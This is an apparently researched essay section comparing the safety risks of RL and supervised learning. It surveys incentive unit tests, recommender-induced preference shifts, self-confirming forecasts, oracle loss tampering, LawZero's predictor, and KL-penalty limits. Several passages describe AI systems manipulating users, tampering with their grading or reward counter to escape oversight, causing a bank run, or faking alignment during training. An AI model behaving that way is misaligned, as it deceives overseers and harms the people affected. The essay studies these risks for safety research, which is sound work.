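Krueger and colleagues treat this as a specification problem because the designers wanted better predictions of the users they had, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between predicting those users better and changing them. Such shifts can also be desirable. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions false by preventing crashes. In medicine, a shift could be harmful. Asthma patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors relied on that prediction and treated them less, their risk would rise.

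### Two small tests

A training procedure does not always teach a model to respond to an incentive. To find out which procedures do, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", tiny problems in which a model can do better in the next round by doing worse in the current one.

The supervised test gives the model no inputs. In each round the model predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² while a hidden switch is on and is 0 while the switch is off. The switch is off in the next round only if the model's current prediction for the second number is above 0.5.

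The best prediction in any single round is 0 for both numbers. With σ² = 1, a model that always predicts this has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2. A model that predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its loss on that number, but the first number is then always 0, so its average loss is only about 1.25, even though it predicts the second number less accurately.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy. If *ŷ* is the prediction for the second number, the average gradient of its loss is 2*ŷ*, so each step moves the prediction back towards 0 whatever the switch does. The benefit comes a round later, when gradient descent treats the state of the switch as fixed. In the experiments, models trained this way almost never exploited the switch.

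The RL test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But the designers wanted a *myopic* agent, one that maximises only its current reward, so they gave future rewards a weight of zero and counted defection as the correct behaviour. Agents trained with a simple policy gradient defected as intended.

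Another RL algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed the same test. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up mostly cooperating, even though future rewards still had a weight of zero. An agent that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its averages therefore make cooperating look better than it is in any single round. The failures occurred only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting state and one invented memory. Without these, it always learned to defect.

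### Copying the best learners

*Population-based training* runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. It is a form of meta-learning, in which one learning procedure adjusts another.

Learners that had passed both tests often failed once population-based training was added, although the loss and the rewards were unchanged. Failures were most common with large populations and short intervals. The RL test used populations of 10 to 1,000 learners, and a larger population is more likely to contain a learner that has adopted the unwanted strategy by chance.

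One explanation is that the selection step optimises over a longer period than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues confirmed that this can happen by replacing population-based training with a method that maximised the total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated in some settings, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one step, so there must be a second cause. In the supervised test, a learner that now predicts more than 0.5 probably did so in the previous round too, so its switch is already off and its current loss averages about 1.25 instead of 2. A comparison based on a single round therefore favours learners that are already benefiting from their earlier predictions. Gradient descent measures how a small change to one learner would affect its loss in its current situation, whereas selection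 compares learners whose situations differ because of what they did before.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, gives each of *N* learners a copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. At step *t*, learner *i* works in copy (*i* + *t*) mod *N*. If *N* is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner uses the same copy twice in that time. A learner that turns off the switch therefore lowers the loss of the competitor that uses that copy next, and gains nothing itself.

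Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten agents with a one-step interval, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the failures of Q-learning.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step works as follows:

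1. A user arrives. Types that are more loyal to the site are more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article this user will click. The site draws one type from these predictions and puts it at the top.
3. The user clicks an article according to their interests, and the recommender learns from the click by supervised learning.
4. The loyalty of that type of user changes by 0.03 times their interest in the top article. Their interest in that type of article rises by 0.003, and the program then rescales their interests.

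The last rule is based on the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily once they have seen it. The researchers cite a study in which seeing a fake news story just once made it seem more accurate.

They ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and repeated them with population-based training that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. Copying made accuracy rise sooner and made the mix of users and their interests change faster. The interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

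Better prediction doesn't fully explain the larger shift. When accuracy was above about 60%, recommenders from population-based training caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without it, though they caused less at lower accuracy. The experiment can't show how much real recommenders change their users, because the rules of the simulation produce some shift whatever the recommender does. The pattern also depended on starting with a balanced audience and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

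Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. The 20 copies of the site start with the same users but become different over time, so a recommender that moves between them gets a different audience each time. Swapping mainly slowed learning in recommenders with ordinary training.

This kind of gaming is also harder to detect than a shortcut. If a wolf classifier has learned to detect snow, testing it on new photographs of wolves on grass will expose the problem. Testing the recommender on new clicks from the news site won't, because those clicks come from an audience it has already changed. The site's owners could instead compare that audience with similar people who have never seen its recommendations.

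In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make a similar comparison before a recommender goes into use. They argue that a recommender trained over a long horizon has a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Their method uses records of past behaviour to train a model of how preferences change, then predicts how a new recommender would change them. Designers can treat the changes that would have happened anyway as safe and penalise the recommender for departing from them. In simulations, recommenders trained this way could avoid manipulative behaviour and still attract engagement. The method depends on how accurately the model predicts changes in users' preferences.

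Studies of real audiences give some support to the simulation's assumptions, but they don't isolate the effect of the recommender's incentive. Krueger and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 US internet users in which use of social media and search engines was associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. Many causes could produce that pattern, and the researchers don't claim that recommenders' incentives are the main one.

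### A forecast that causes a bank run

A *self-confirming prediction* comes true because someone made it. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run next month if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors ignore forecasts below 20%, but a forecast of 20% or more makes so many of them withdraw their money that the chance of a run rises to 99%. A forecaster could therefore publish either 5% or 99% and be accurate.

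The table shows the average cross-entropy loss for three forecasts, first when depositors see them and then when nobody does.

| Forecast | Chance of a run if published | Loss if published | Chance of a run if hidden | Loss if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.69 | 5% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 5% | 4.38 |

Among published forecasts, 99% has the lowest loss, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than an unlikely one. Gradient descent moves each forecast towards the outcomes that followed it, not towards the forecast with the lowest loss. A model that starts below 20% therefore settles at 5%, and one that starts above 20% settles at 99%. But if developers trained several forecasters and kept the one with the lowest loss, they would choose the one that causes the run.

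Independent labels remove this incentive. If the forecast stays sealed until the month is over, it can't affect whether a run occurs. A forecast of 5% then has the lowest loss, and a forecast of 99% has a loss about 22 times as high.

Publishing the forecast can still do damage. If a weaker bank has a 25% chance of a run, a model trained on sealed forecasts will correctly answer 25%, and publishing that number will almost certainly cause the run. Independent labelling stops training from rewarding a forecast for its effects, but whoever publishes the forecast still has to consider those effects.

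### Whether an oracle could tamper with its own loss

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes a way to train one with labels that are independent of its answers. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether the answer goes to a user or is used for training. In training, people may read the question to produce the label, but nobody sees the answer, which stays sealed until a program compares it with the label. Because the draw comes after the answer, the oracle cannot behave differently in training.

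Wei Dai argued that this was safer than RL because only an automatic system ever receives the training answers, and it simply computes the distance between each answer and its label. That seemed to leave nothing to hack and to make self-confirming predictions impossible.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, replied that a physical machine computes the loss, and that the oracle's output could affect this machine. He compared making the machine hard to hack to locking a dangerous system in a box, because the developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to harm them. Wei Dai asked whether the risk would at least be much smaller if the answer simply sat in a memory buffer until the comparison.

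Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, answered that gradient descent doesn't optimise for tampering. The gradient measures how a different answer would change the distance to a given label, not how the answer might interfere with the computer that calculates this distance. Christiano therefore placed Turner's worry under *inner alignment*, the question of whether a trained model acquires the goal its training was meant to produce. He agreed that a model that tampered its way to zero loss would stop being corrected, but said the same was true of a model that tampered with its training in any other way.

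Wei Dai then distinguished two possible models, one that aims to make its answer close to the label and one that aims to make the grading machine record a low number. Both behave identically in training unless a chance to tamper arises, so developers can't tell them apart by their scores. Even the first model could be dangerous, because it might change the label to match its answer. In the bank example, an oracle that had found a way out of its sealed system could start a bank run to make its prediction of one come true. Developers would need a model that answers as if it had no influence on the label, which Wei Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

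Wei Dai later revised the original claim and marked the change in the post. The revised claim still gives supervised learning two advantages. Its loss is usually simpler to compute than a reward and so harder to hack, though perhaps safety shouldn't depend on that. It also doesn't explore, so it can't find a way to hack the loss by chance, as RL can. Tampering in supervised learning would have to come from a model that had learned to pursue a low loss, while in RL it could also come from the training procedure.

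This narrower claim is more convincing than the original. It agrees with the bank example and with the supervised unit test, in which models trained by gradient descent did not exploit the incentive until the researchers added selection between learners. In the same discussion, the researcher Evan Hubinger similarly attributed planning beyond the current episode to the training objective if population-based training produces it, because that objective rewards such planning, and to a failure of inner alignment if ordinary training produces it.

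Hubinger thought this second failure quite plausible, since models that plan ahead might be easier for training to find. Wei Dai doubted that gradient descent would produce it, because gradient descent should weaken any tendency to optimize for later episodes as long as that tendency worsens the current answer. The unit tests can't show who is right, because the policy in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter, and a model that forms plans would need far more.

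### LawZero's disinterested predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, extend the idea of independent labels to a general predictor. They work mostly at LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to make AI safe by design. By *disinterested* they mean that the predictor has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The proposal has three stages:

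1. *Preparing the data.* A program rewrites each source as statements that are true or false. It records measurements and proofs as facts, but most other text only as evidence that someone said something. The model then has to estimate whether the claim is true instead of imitating the speaker.
2. *Training.* The predictor learns to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and a fixed dataset.
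3. *Use.* Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

The central rule is that nothing in training may depend on what happens when people use the predictions. This excludes RL with rewards for later outcomes. It also excludes choosing between saved versions of the model by their errors after release, because that could favour the forecaster that causes the bank run.

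The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. For a published forecast *q*, Bengio and colleagues write the condition for consistency as

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*)).

Here *Q* is the predictor's probability that *y* happens given the circumstances *x*, and "do" means that someone publishes *q*, whatever the reason. In the bank example, *y* is a run, and both 5% and 99% satisfy the condition. The separate code has to choose between them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the safer outcome. If no forecast satisfies the condition, the code can choose one that comes close to satisfying it.

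The main safety result is an upper bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* · *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of loss, among all those that random initialisation could produce. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated underestimates of danger. They expect *C* to be small because no training signal favours such underestimates.

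The theorem assumes that *C* is small but doesn't prove it, so the bound is only as strong as the case for that assumption. If Hubinger is right that training easily finds models with goals of their own, *C* could be large even if no signal rewards harm. Bengio and colleagues call the remaining risk accidental and argue that it is limited, but they concede that their formal requirement on training is difficult to test from a system's behaviour. They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so nobody could check them.

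The argument doesn't cover misuse, malicious prompts, interactions between several predictors, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also assumes that nobody chose the data to steer the predictor. The paper gives only requirements for the program that prepares the data, not a finished method, although LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the framework as a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI.

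Critics of an earlier version of the proposal objected that it separates predictors from agents too sharply. A model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when a simple program plays the move with the highest rating. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build an agent around their predictor and say that their guarantee would not cover that agent. Other critics doubted that a system could learn what causes what without acting in the world. A fixed dataset can include the results of past experiments, which answers part of this objection, but the predictor could not run the next experiment itself.

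## Which arguments make the risks of the two different

The horse classifier and the circling boat show that both kinds of training produce gaming, but the risks may still differ. Gaming alone doesn't make a kind of training dangerous, since a boat that circles in a video game harms nobody. One kind is riskier than the other only if it has a property the other lacks that makes gaming more likely, more harmful or harder to notice. People who consider RL riskier have pointed to at least six such properties. Most of the objections accept that the property is dangerous but deny that it is specific to RL.

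### Searching for flaws by trial

The boat found the lagoon through its own movements. A classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs does not explore, so it can only pick up flaws that are already in the data.

The objection is that this is a difference between online and offline learning, rather than between RL and supervised learning. *Offline RL* trains a policy on a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards, usually produced by other policies or by people. The policy makes no trials of its own during training. If the reward were the source of the danger, a wrong reward should do as much damage in offline RL as in online RL.

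*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that training on wrong rewards often does very little damage. The study replaced the rewards in standard datasets of simulated robots with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In one task, a robot called the hopper is meant to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policies that had produced the data, and better than plain imitation of the data. Some even beat policies trained on the true reward. The policies trained on wrong rewards also kept the hopper upright for longer, although none of those rewards encouraged this.

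Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, and attribute the effect to the combination of the algorithms and the data. Offline RL algorithms are usually *pessimistic*, meaning they assume the worst about actions missing from the data, so the resulting policy tends to stay in situations that the data cover. In the hopper data, it can do this only by continuing to hop, because each recording stopped when the robot fell. The researchers call this tendency a "survival instinct", though it comes from the way the algorithm estimates rewards.

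In their analysis, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise *J*_wrong(π), subject to *J*_out(π) ≤ 0.

*J*_wrong(π) is the total that policy π earns under the wrong reward, and *J*_out(π) measures how often π does something that never occurs in the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good at the real task, the reward hardly matters.

For example, suppose the reversed reward is −0.5 for every step the hopper stays up, the lowest possible reward is −1, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. Staying up forever gives a total of −50. If a fall after ten steps ended the losses, falling would give −4.8, and the best policy would be to fall. A pessimistic algorithm instead assigns a reward of −1 to every step after the fall. The total for falling is then about −95, so the policy learns to stay up. The researchers' set-up helped produce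 this result, because before training on wrong rewards they removed the steps at which a fall had ended a recording, which left the algorithms with no data on what follows a fall.

Wrong rewards did not always work. In a running task whose recordings all had the same length, they mostly produced policies no better than imitation. They also generally did worse than the true reward on datasets that mixed the behaviour of many policies. Such datasets offered many ways to stay within the data, including poor ones, so more varied data can make a wrong reward more harmful. On a walking task, one algorithm failed almost completely with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues also warn that data can be biased in the wrong direction, and that even the right reward may then not lead to the right behaviour.

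These results support the objection, since a wrong reward often did little harm when the system could not run its own trials. But the policies avoided exploits by avoiding nearly everything the data did not contain, which is a limitation because developers often use RL to find solutions that nobody has demonstrated. Some methods outside RL, such as best-of-*n* sampling and the news recommender, also use a model's own outputs. The argument therefore applies to online RL, which includes most of the famous examples of gaming, but not to every use of rewards.

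### Sparse rewards and dense labels

A label specifies the correct answer, whereas a reward only scores the answer the model gives, and a *sparse* reward does so rarely. Suppose a robot takes ten steps, each to the north, south, east or west, and should end up three steps north and three steps east of its starting point. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of steps, 11,340 end in the right place. A label for every step would make only one of them correct. A reward for arriving would give all 11,340 the same score, including any that cross a flower bed. The longer the task and the more freedom the environment allows, the harder it is to predict which solution training will find.

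An agent rarely learns anything from a very sparse reward alone. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row from four options each, random choices succeed about once in a trillion attempts. The robot arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking bricks until its designers added rewards for intermediate steps. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) notes that designers commonly craft the reward by hand to encourage a particular solution, or derive it from demonstrations. The paper's own experiments used varied environments to encourage robust behaviour.

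One objection is that, in practice, RL on language models is far more constrained than a free search for reward. Much of the guidance comes from pretraining, since RL starts from a model that already writes much as people do, and developers often add a KL penalty to keep it close to that starting point.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that the KL penalty constrains a capable system very much. Even if the original model carefully imitates trustworthy people, in an unfamiliar situation it has too little information to rule out everything they would never do, so it gives some of that behaviour a small probability. RL can then make this behaviour common with a modest increase in KL divergence. Simple behaviour is the hardest to rule out, because a good imitator gives simple explanations more probability, and "get as much reward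 as possible" is simple to describe.

The researchers prove a version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every explanation a computer program could express. An explanation that takes *n* bits to write starts with a weight of 2^(−*n*). Any explanation of how people act can be extended with the instruction "after a certain event that has never happened before, maximise reward". If the instruction takes 20 bits (a real one would need more), the extended explanation starts with about a millionth of the original's weight and keeps that ratio until the event occurs, because the two make the same predictions up to then. A policy that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore has a KL divergence of at most about log 2^20, or 14, however long it continues. Collecting more data on people helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

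Cohen and colleagues then used RL to train a policy based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a chat, while Mixtral itself played the student. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they limited the total KL divergence of each chat to 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence, but they made further silence likely, so later silences added very little. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently.

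When another language model compared the chats, it preferred the original Mixtral's to those produced under the limit of 10 in 85% of cases, and to those produced under the limit of 20 in 89%. A KL divergence of 10 is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 chats happen every time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it.

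Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment confirms only part of the theory. Saying nothing is a simple behavior, but its high reward isn't what makes it simple, and no real model is an ideal imitator. Still, starting from an imitator protects less than the objection assumes.

The argument about sparse rewards is sound, but it concerns how tightly the feedback constrains the model's output, which varies within both supervised learning and RL. CycleGAN's training used no RL, yet its feedback allowed the first network to output many different maps. Conversely, RL designers can choose a reward that makes the policy gradient point in the same direction as the supervised gradient.

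### The ceiling of imitation

A system trained to imitate people scores best by doing what people would do, whereas one trained on rewards can score best by doing something no person would or could do.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an undated manuscript, Cohen and Hutter base a safety argument on this difference. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person. Since an advanced imitator should imitate well, its training pushes it towards a safe target.

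Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments that imitation could cause extinction anyway, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the whole. One is that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which might find that seizing control is the best plan. They answer that imitation requires only the kind of planning people do, which is often good but rather lazy, and that a system can compute a plan without carrying it out. Another argument is that "do this optimally" is simpler to learn than "do this as a person would". They answer that the model has to fit all of its data, and that nobody in the data took over the world to make sure of finishing a task.

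*Deceptive alignment* is harder to dismiss. In this scenario, a model with its own goals imitates people well during training so that its parameters don't change, and pursues those goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would still need a part that works out what a person would do. The part with its own goals would only approve the result without making it more accurate, so training would tend to weaken that part or use it for something else. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and it does not settle the disagreement between Wei Dai and Hubinger over whether ordinary training could produce a model that plans beyond its current answer.

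Others treat the ceiling as a drawback. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says the basic problem with imitation is that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a cautious RL agent that learns from a human mentor. The agent's main advantage over imitation would be that it might do much better than some mentors, although the evidence for this is a toy example and informal reasoning.

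An imitator can exceed this ceiling by combining what many people know. Suppose 80% of writers answer each of 100 questions correctly, and different writers get different questions wrong. A model that learns to give the writers' most common answer to each question gets all 100 right, while a typical writer gets 80.

RL can learn behavior that is not in its data, even when the dataset is fixed. Suppose a delivery robot has records of three trips. One went from the depot through the market to a locked door and earned 0, one went from the depot to a parcel locker and earned 5, and one started at the market, reached the customer and earned 10. Copying the best trip from the depot leads to the locker. Q-learning, when it counts future rewards, values the market at 10, because that is the best recorded result from there. It therefore learns to go from the depot through the market to the customer,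 a trip that is not in the records.

One objection is that the ceiling depends on who or what supplied the examples. Engineers can train a policy by RL and then train another model to imitate it by supervised learning. The copy can pick up any exploits the original found, much as Khalifa and colleagues' models copied the cheating in o4-mini's solutions. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about imitating people, so it doesn't show that such a copy would be safe.

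The other objection is that a model may make poorer use of its knowledge without RL. Developers may then need a more capable model to get the same work done, and the extra capability could itself be dangerous.

The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that predicting human text puts only weak pressure on a model to surpass people. A commenter replied that, for a given level of ability, a weaker text generator trained with RL to reason in readable steps would be better than a stronger one whose reasoning is hidden. The original poster disagreed on two grounds. First, if RL rewards only the final result, the written steps may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. Second, comparing models of equal ability is a mistake, because the priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of ability. The right comparison depends on whether developers would accept less capable systems,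 and the commenter doubted that they would.

### Rewards over many steps

An agent that earns rewards over many steps can gain by first acquiring the means to earn more later, such as money, computing power or control over whatever measures the reward. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner to recognise an incentive to escape human oversight and interfere with how it receives its reward, if its available actions make this possible and several other conditions hold. They also cite a formal model in which the policies that earn the most reward tend to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal.

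Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by doing its task. It could instead spend 20 steps gaining control of the reward counter, earning nothing, and then record 10 per step. Over *T* steps, doing the task earns *T* and tampering earns 10(*T* − 20), so tampering earns more only if *T* is at least 23. If the task has no fixed end, designers usually give each step γ times as much weight as the one before. Tampering then has the higher weighted total if 10γ^20 is greater than 1, or γ is above about 0.89.

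Ordinary supervised learning creates no such incentive. The pneumonia network's loss on one X-ray doesn't depend on its answers to earlier ones, so training doesn't favor preparing for later X-rays.

But the designer chooses the time horizon *T* and the discount factor γ. An agent that receives rewards only for its current step can't benefit from resources it could only use later. Similarly, when developers use RL to train a language model on separate mathematics problems, each attempt usually ends with an answer and a score.

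However, a short horizon doesn't fully solve the problem, since Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning and population-based training can still favour longer-term effects. Many useful tasks also require an agent to look beyond the next step. An agent rewarded only for its speed over the next second, for example, would not learn to slow down before a bend. Designers can remove much of the incentive to gain resources only by giving up some of the tasks for which people want RL.

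### Policies and agents

RL produces a policy, and whether that policy works by planning towards a goal is a separate question. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, Turner argues that the common description of the policy as an agent that pursues reward assumes what needs to be shown. Turner compares calling it an agent from the start to a detective calling a suspect a criminal. Researchers already used the term “agent” in 1995, before the era of deep learning, so it doesn't reflect any discovery about how neural networks trained by RL work.

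The policy gradient supports this view. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action, but the policy doesn't need to represent the reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin that earned its reward.

Turner also lists evidence for the opposite view but considers much of it weak:

- People use RL for games and robots, where the tasks seem to require independent action.
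- RL can reinforce behaviour that people can't demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip.
- In many RL algorithms, the policy's current behaviour affects its later training data.
- One study reports that RLHF made language models more likely to seek power.
- Brains seem to learn partly by something like RL, and people do sometimes pursue goals.

Turner leans towards the view that RL combines abilities from pretraining into the pursuit of goals. But Turner doesn't consider RL much more dangerous than other ways of adjusting a network's parameters, and warns that a model trained only to predict text could also seek power.

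A reviewer commenting below the essay agrees that a policy is not necessarily an agent but says Turner takes the point too far. The reviewer offers two informal definitions. The first is that an agent learns how its environment works, uses this knowledge to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plan. The second is that an agent effectively pursues a goal in a wide range of unfamiliar environments. A finished policy may meet neither definition, for example if it works only in the environment where it was trained. The reviewer thinks the whole RL system, including the training procedure, is more plausibly an agent, especially if it keeps learning while in use.

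Some RL methods also include a search for high scores. Q-learning usually chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, and AlphaGo looked ahead for moves likely to win. The basic policy gradient does no such search. RL is also not the only way to make an agent. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* points out that people can turn a capable language model into an agent by telling it to keep pursuing a goal with the tools it has.

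The safest conclusion is that RL can produce agents that pursue reward, but doesn't do so by definition. To find out what a particular policy pursues, researchers have to examine it, or at least test it in new situations.

### Competent failures and important uses

The boat failed competently, steering well towards the wrong result, while a classifier that relies on snow just gives some wrong labels.

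Suppose a classifier gives an unintended answer in 1% of cases, or about ten times in 1,000. Now suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of entering a loop like the one in the lagoon, and never leaves once it enters. Over 1,000 steps, it will spend about 900 in the loop on average. If the agent controls money or a machine instead of a boat in a game, the damage can grow until someone intervenes.

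The objection is that this argument concerns what people use a system for, not how they trained it. A robot trained by imitation also takes one action after another, and an early mistake can put it in a situation that its demonstrators never met. A classifier can also influence important decisions. Amazon's tool rated job applicants, and a hospital might use a pneumonia network to decide whose X-ray a doctor sees first. If that network gave as many false alarms as the one tested on the Indiana images, it could do more harm than a game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles.

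The risk of RL also depends on what it is used for. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* pointed out that developers were using RL to get correct answers to questions, not to accomplish things in the world, and that this made some of the post's concerns less pressing. The author agreed that RL for real-world tasks is far more dangerous than RL for difficult mathematics, but thought that even RL for difficult mathematics is more dangerous than ordinary language modelling. The author also worried that training on real-world tasks would soon become common.

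The objection is right that deployment determines much of the harm. But training method and use are related, because people often choose RL when they need a system to act. Among the systems people build, those trained with RL might therefore do more harm, even if the training method is not the cause.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases on five of the six properties. It omits the pursuit of reward because the experiments did not test whether the systems had an internal goal of earning reward.

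| Case | Uses its own outputs in training or selection | Feedback leaves the output open | Can score higher by surpassing its examples | Earlier outputs affect later scores | What the output controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia networks | No | No | No | No | A diagnosis, if doctors use it |
| Horse classifier | No | No | No | No | A label |
| CycleGAN | Yes | Yes | Has no paired examples | No | A map |
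| Racing boat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A boat in a game |
| Answers optimised against a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within one answer | Text |
| Language model after pretraining only | No | No | No | No | Text |
| Language model after RL on checked tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within one task | Text, code and sometimes tools |
| News recommender | Yes | No | No | Yes | What readers see |

The racing boat has all four of the training-related properties. CycleGAN and the recommender each have two of them, though neither uses RL, and answers chosen by best-of-*n* sampling also have several.

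The lack of a ceiling is the property most closely tied to RL itself. Supervised learning trains a model to match labels, but a reward can favour behaviour that no example contains, even when the dataset is fixed. Online RL, the usual form, searches by trial and error, but other methods can search too. Sparse feedback and long horizons often accompany RL, but designers can avoid them in RL or introduce them elsewhere. What the output controls depends on how the system is deployed. A tendency to produce agents that pursue reward would be a risk of RL itself, but the evidence so far suggests that it depends on the algorithm and the particular policy.
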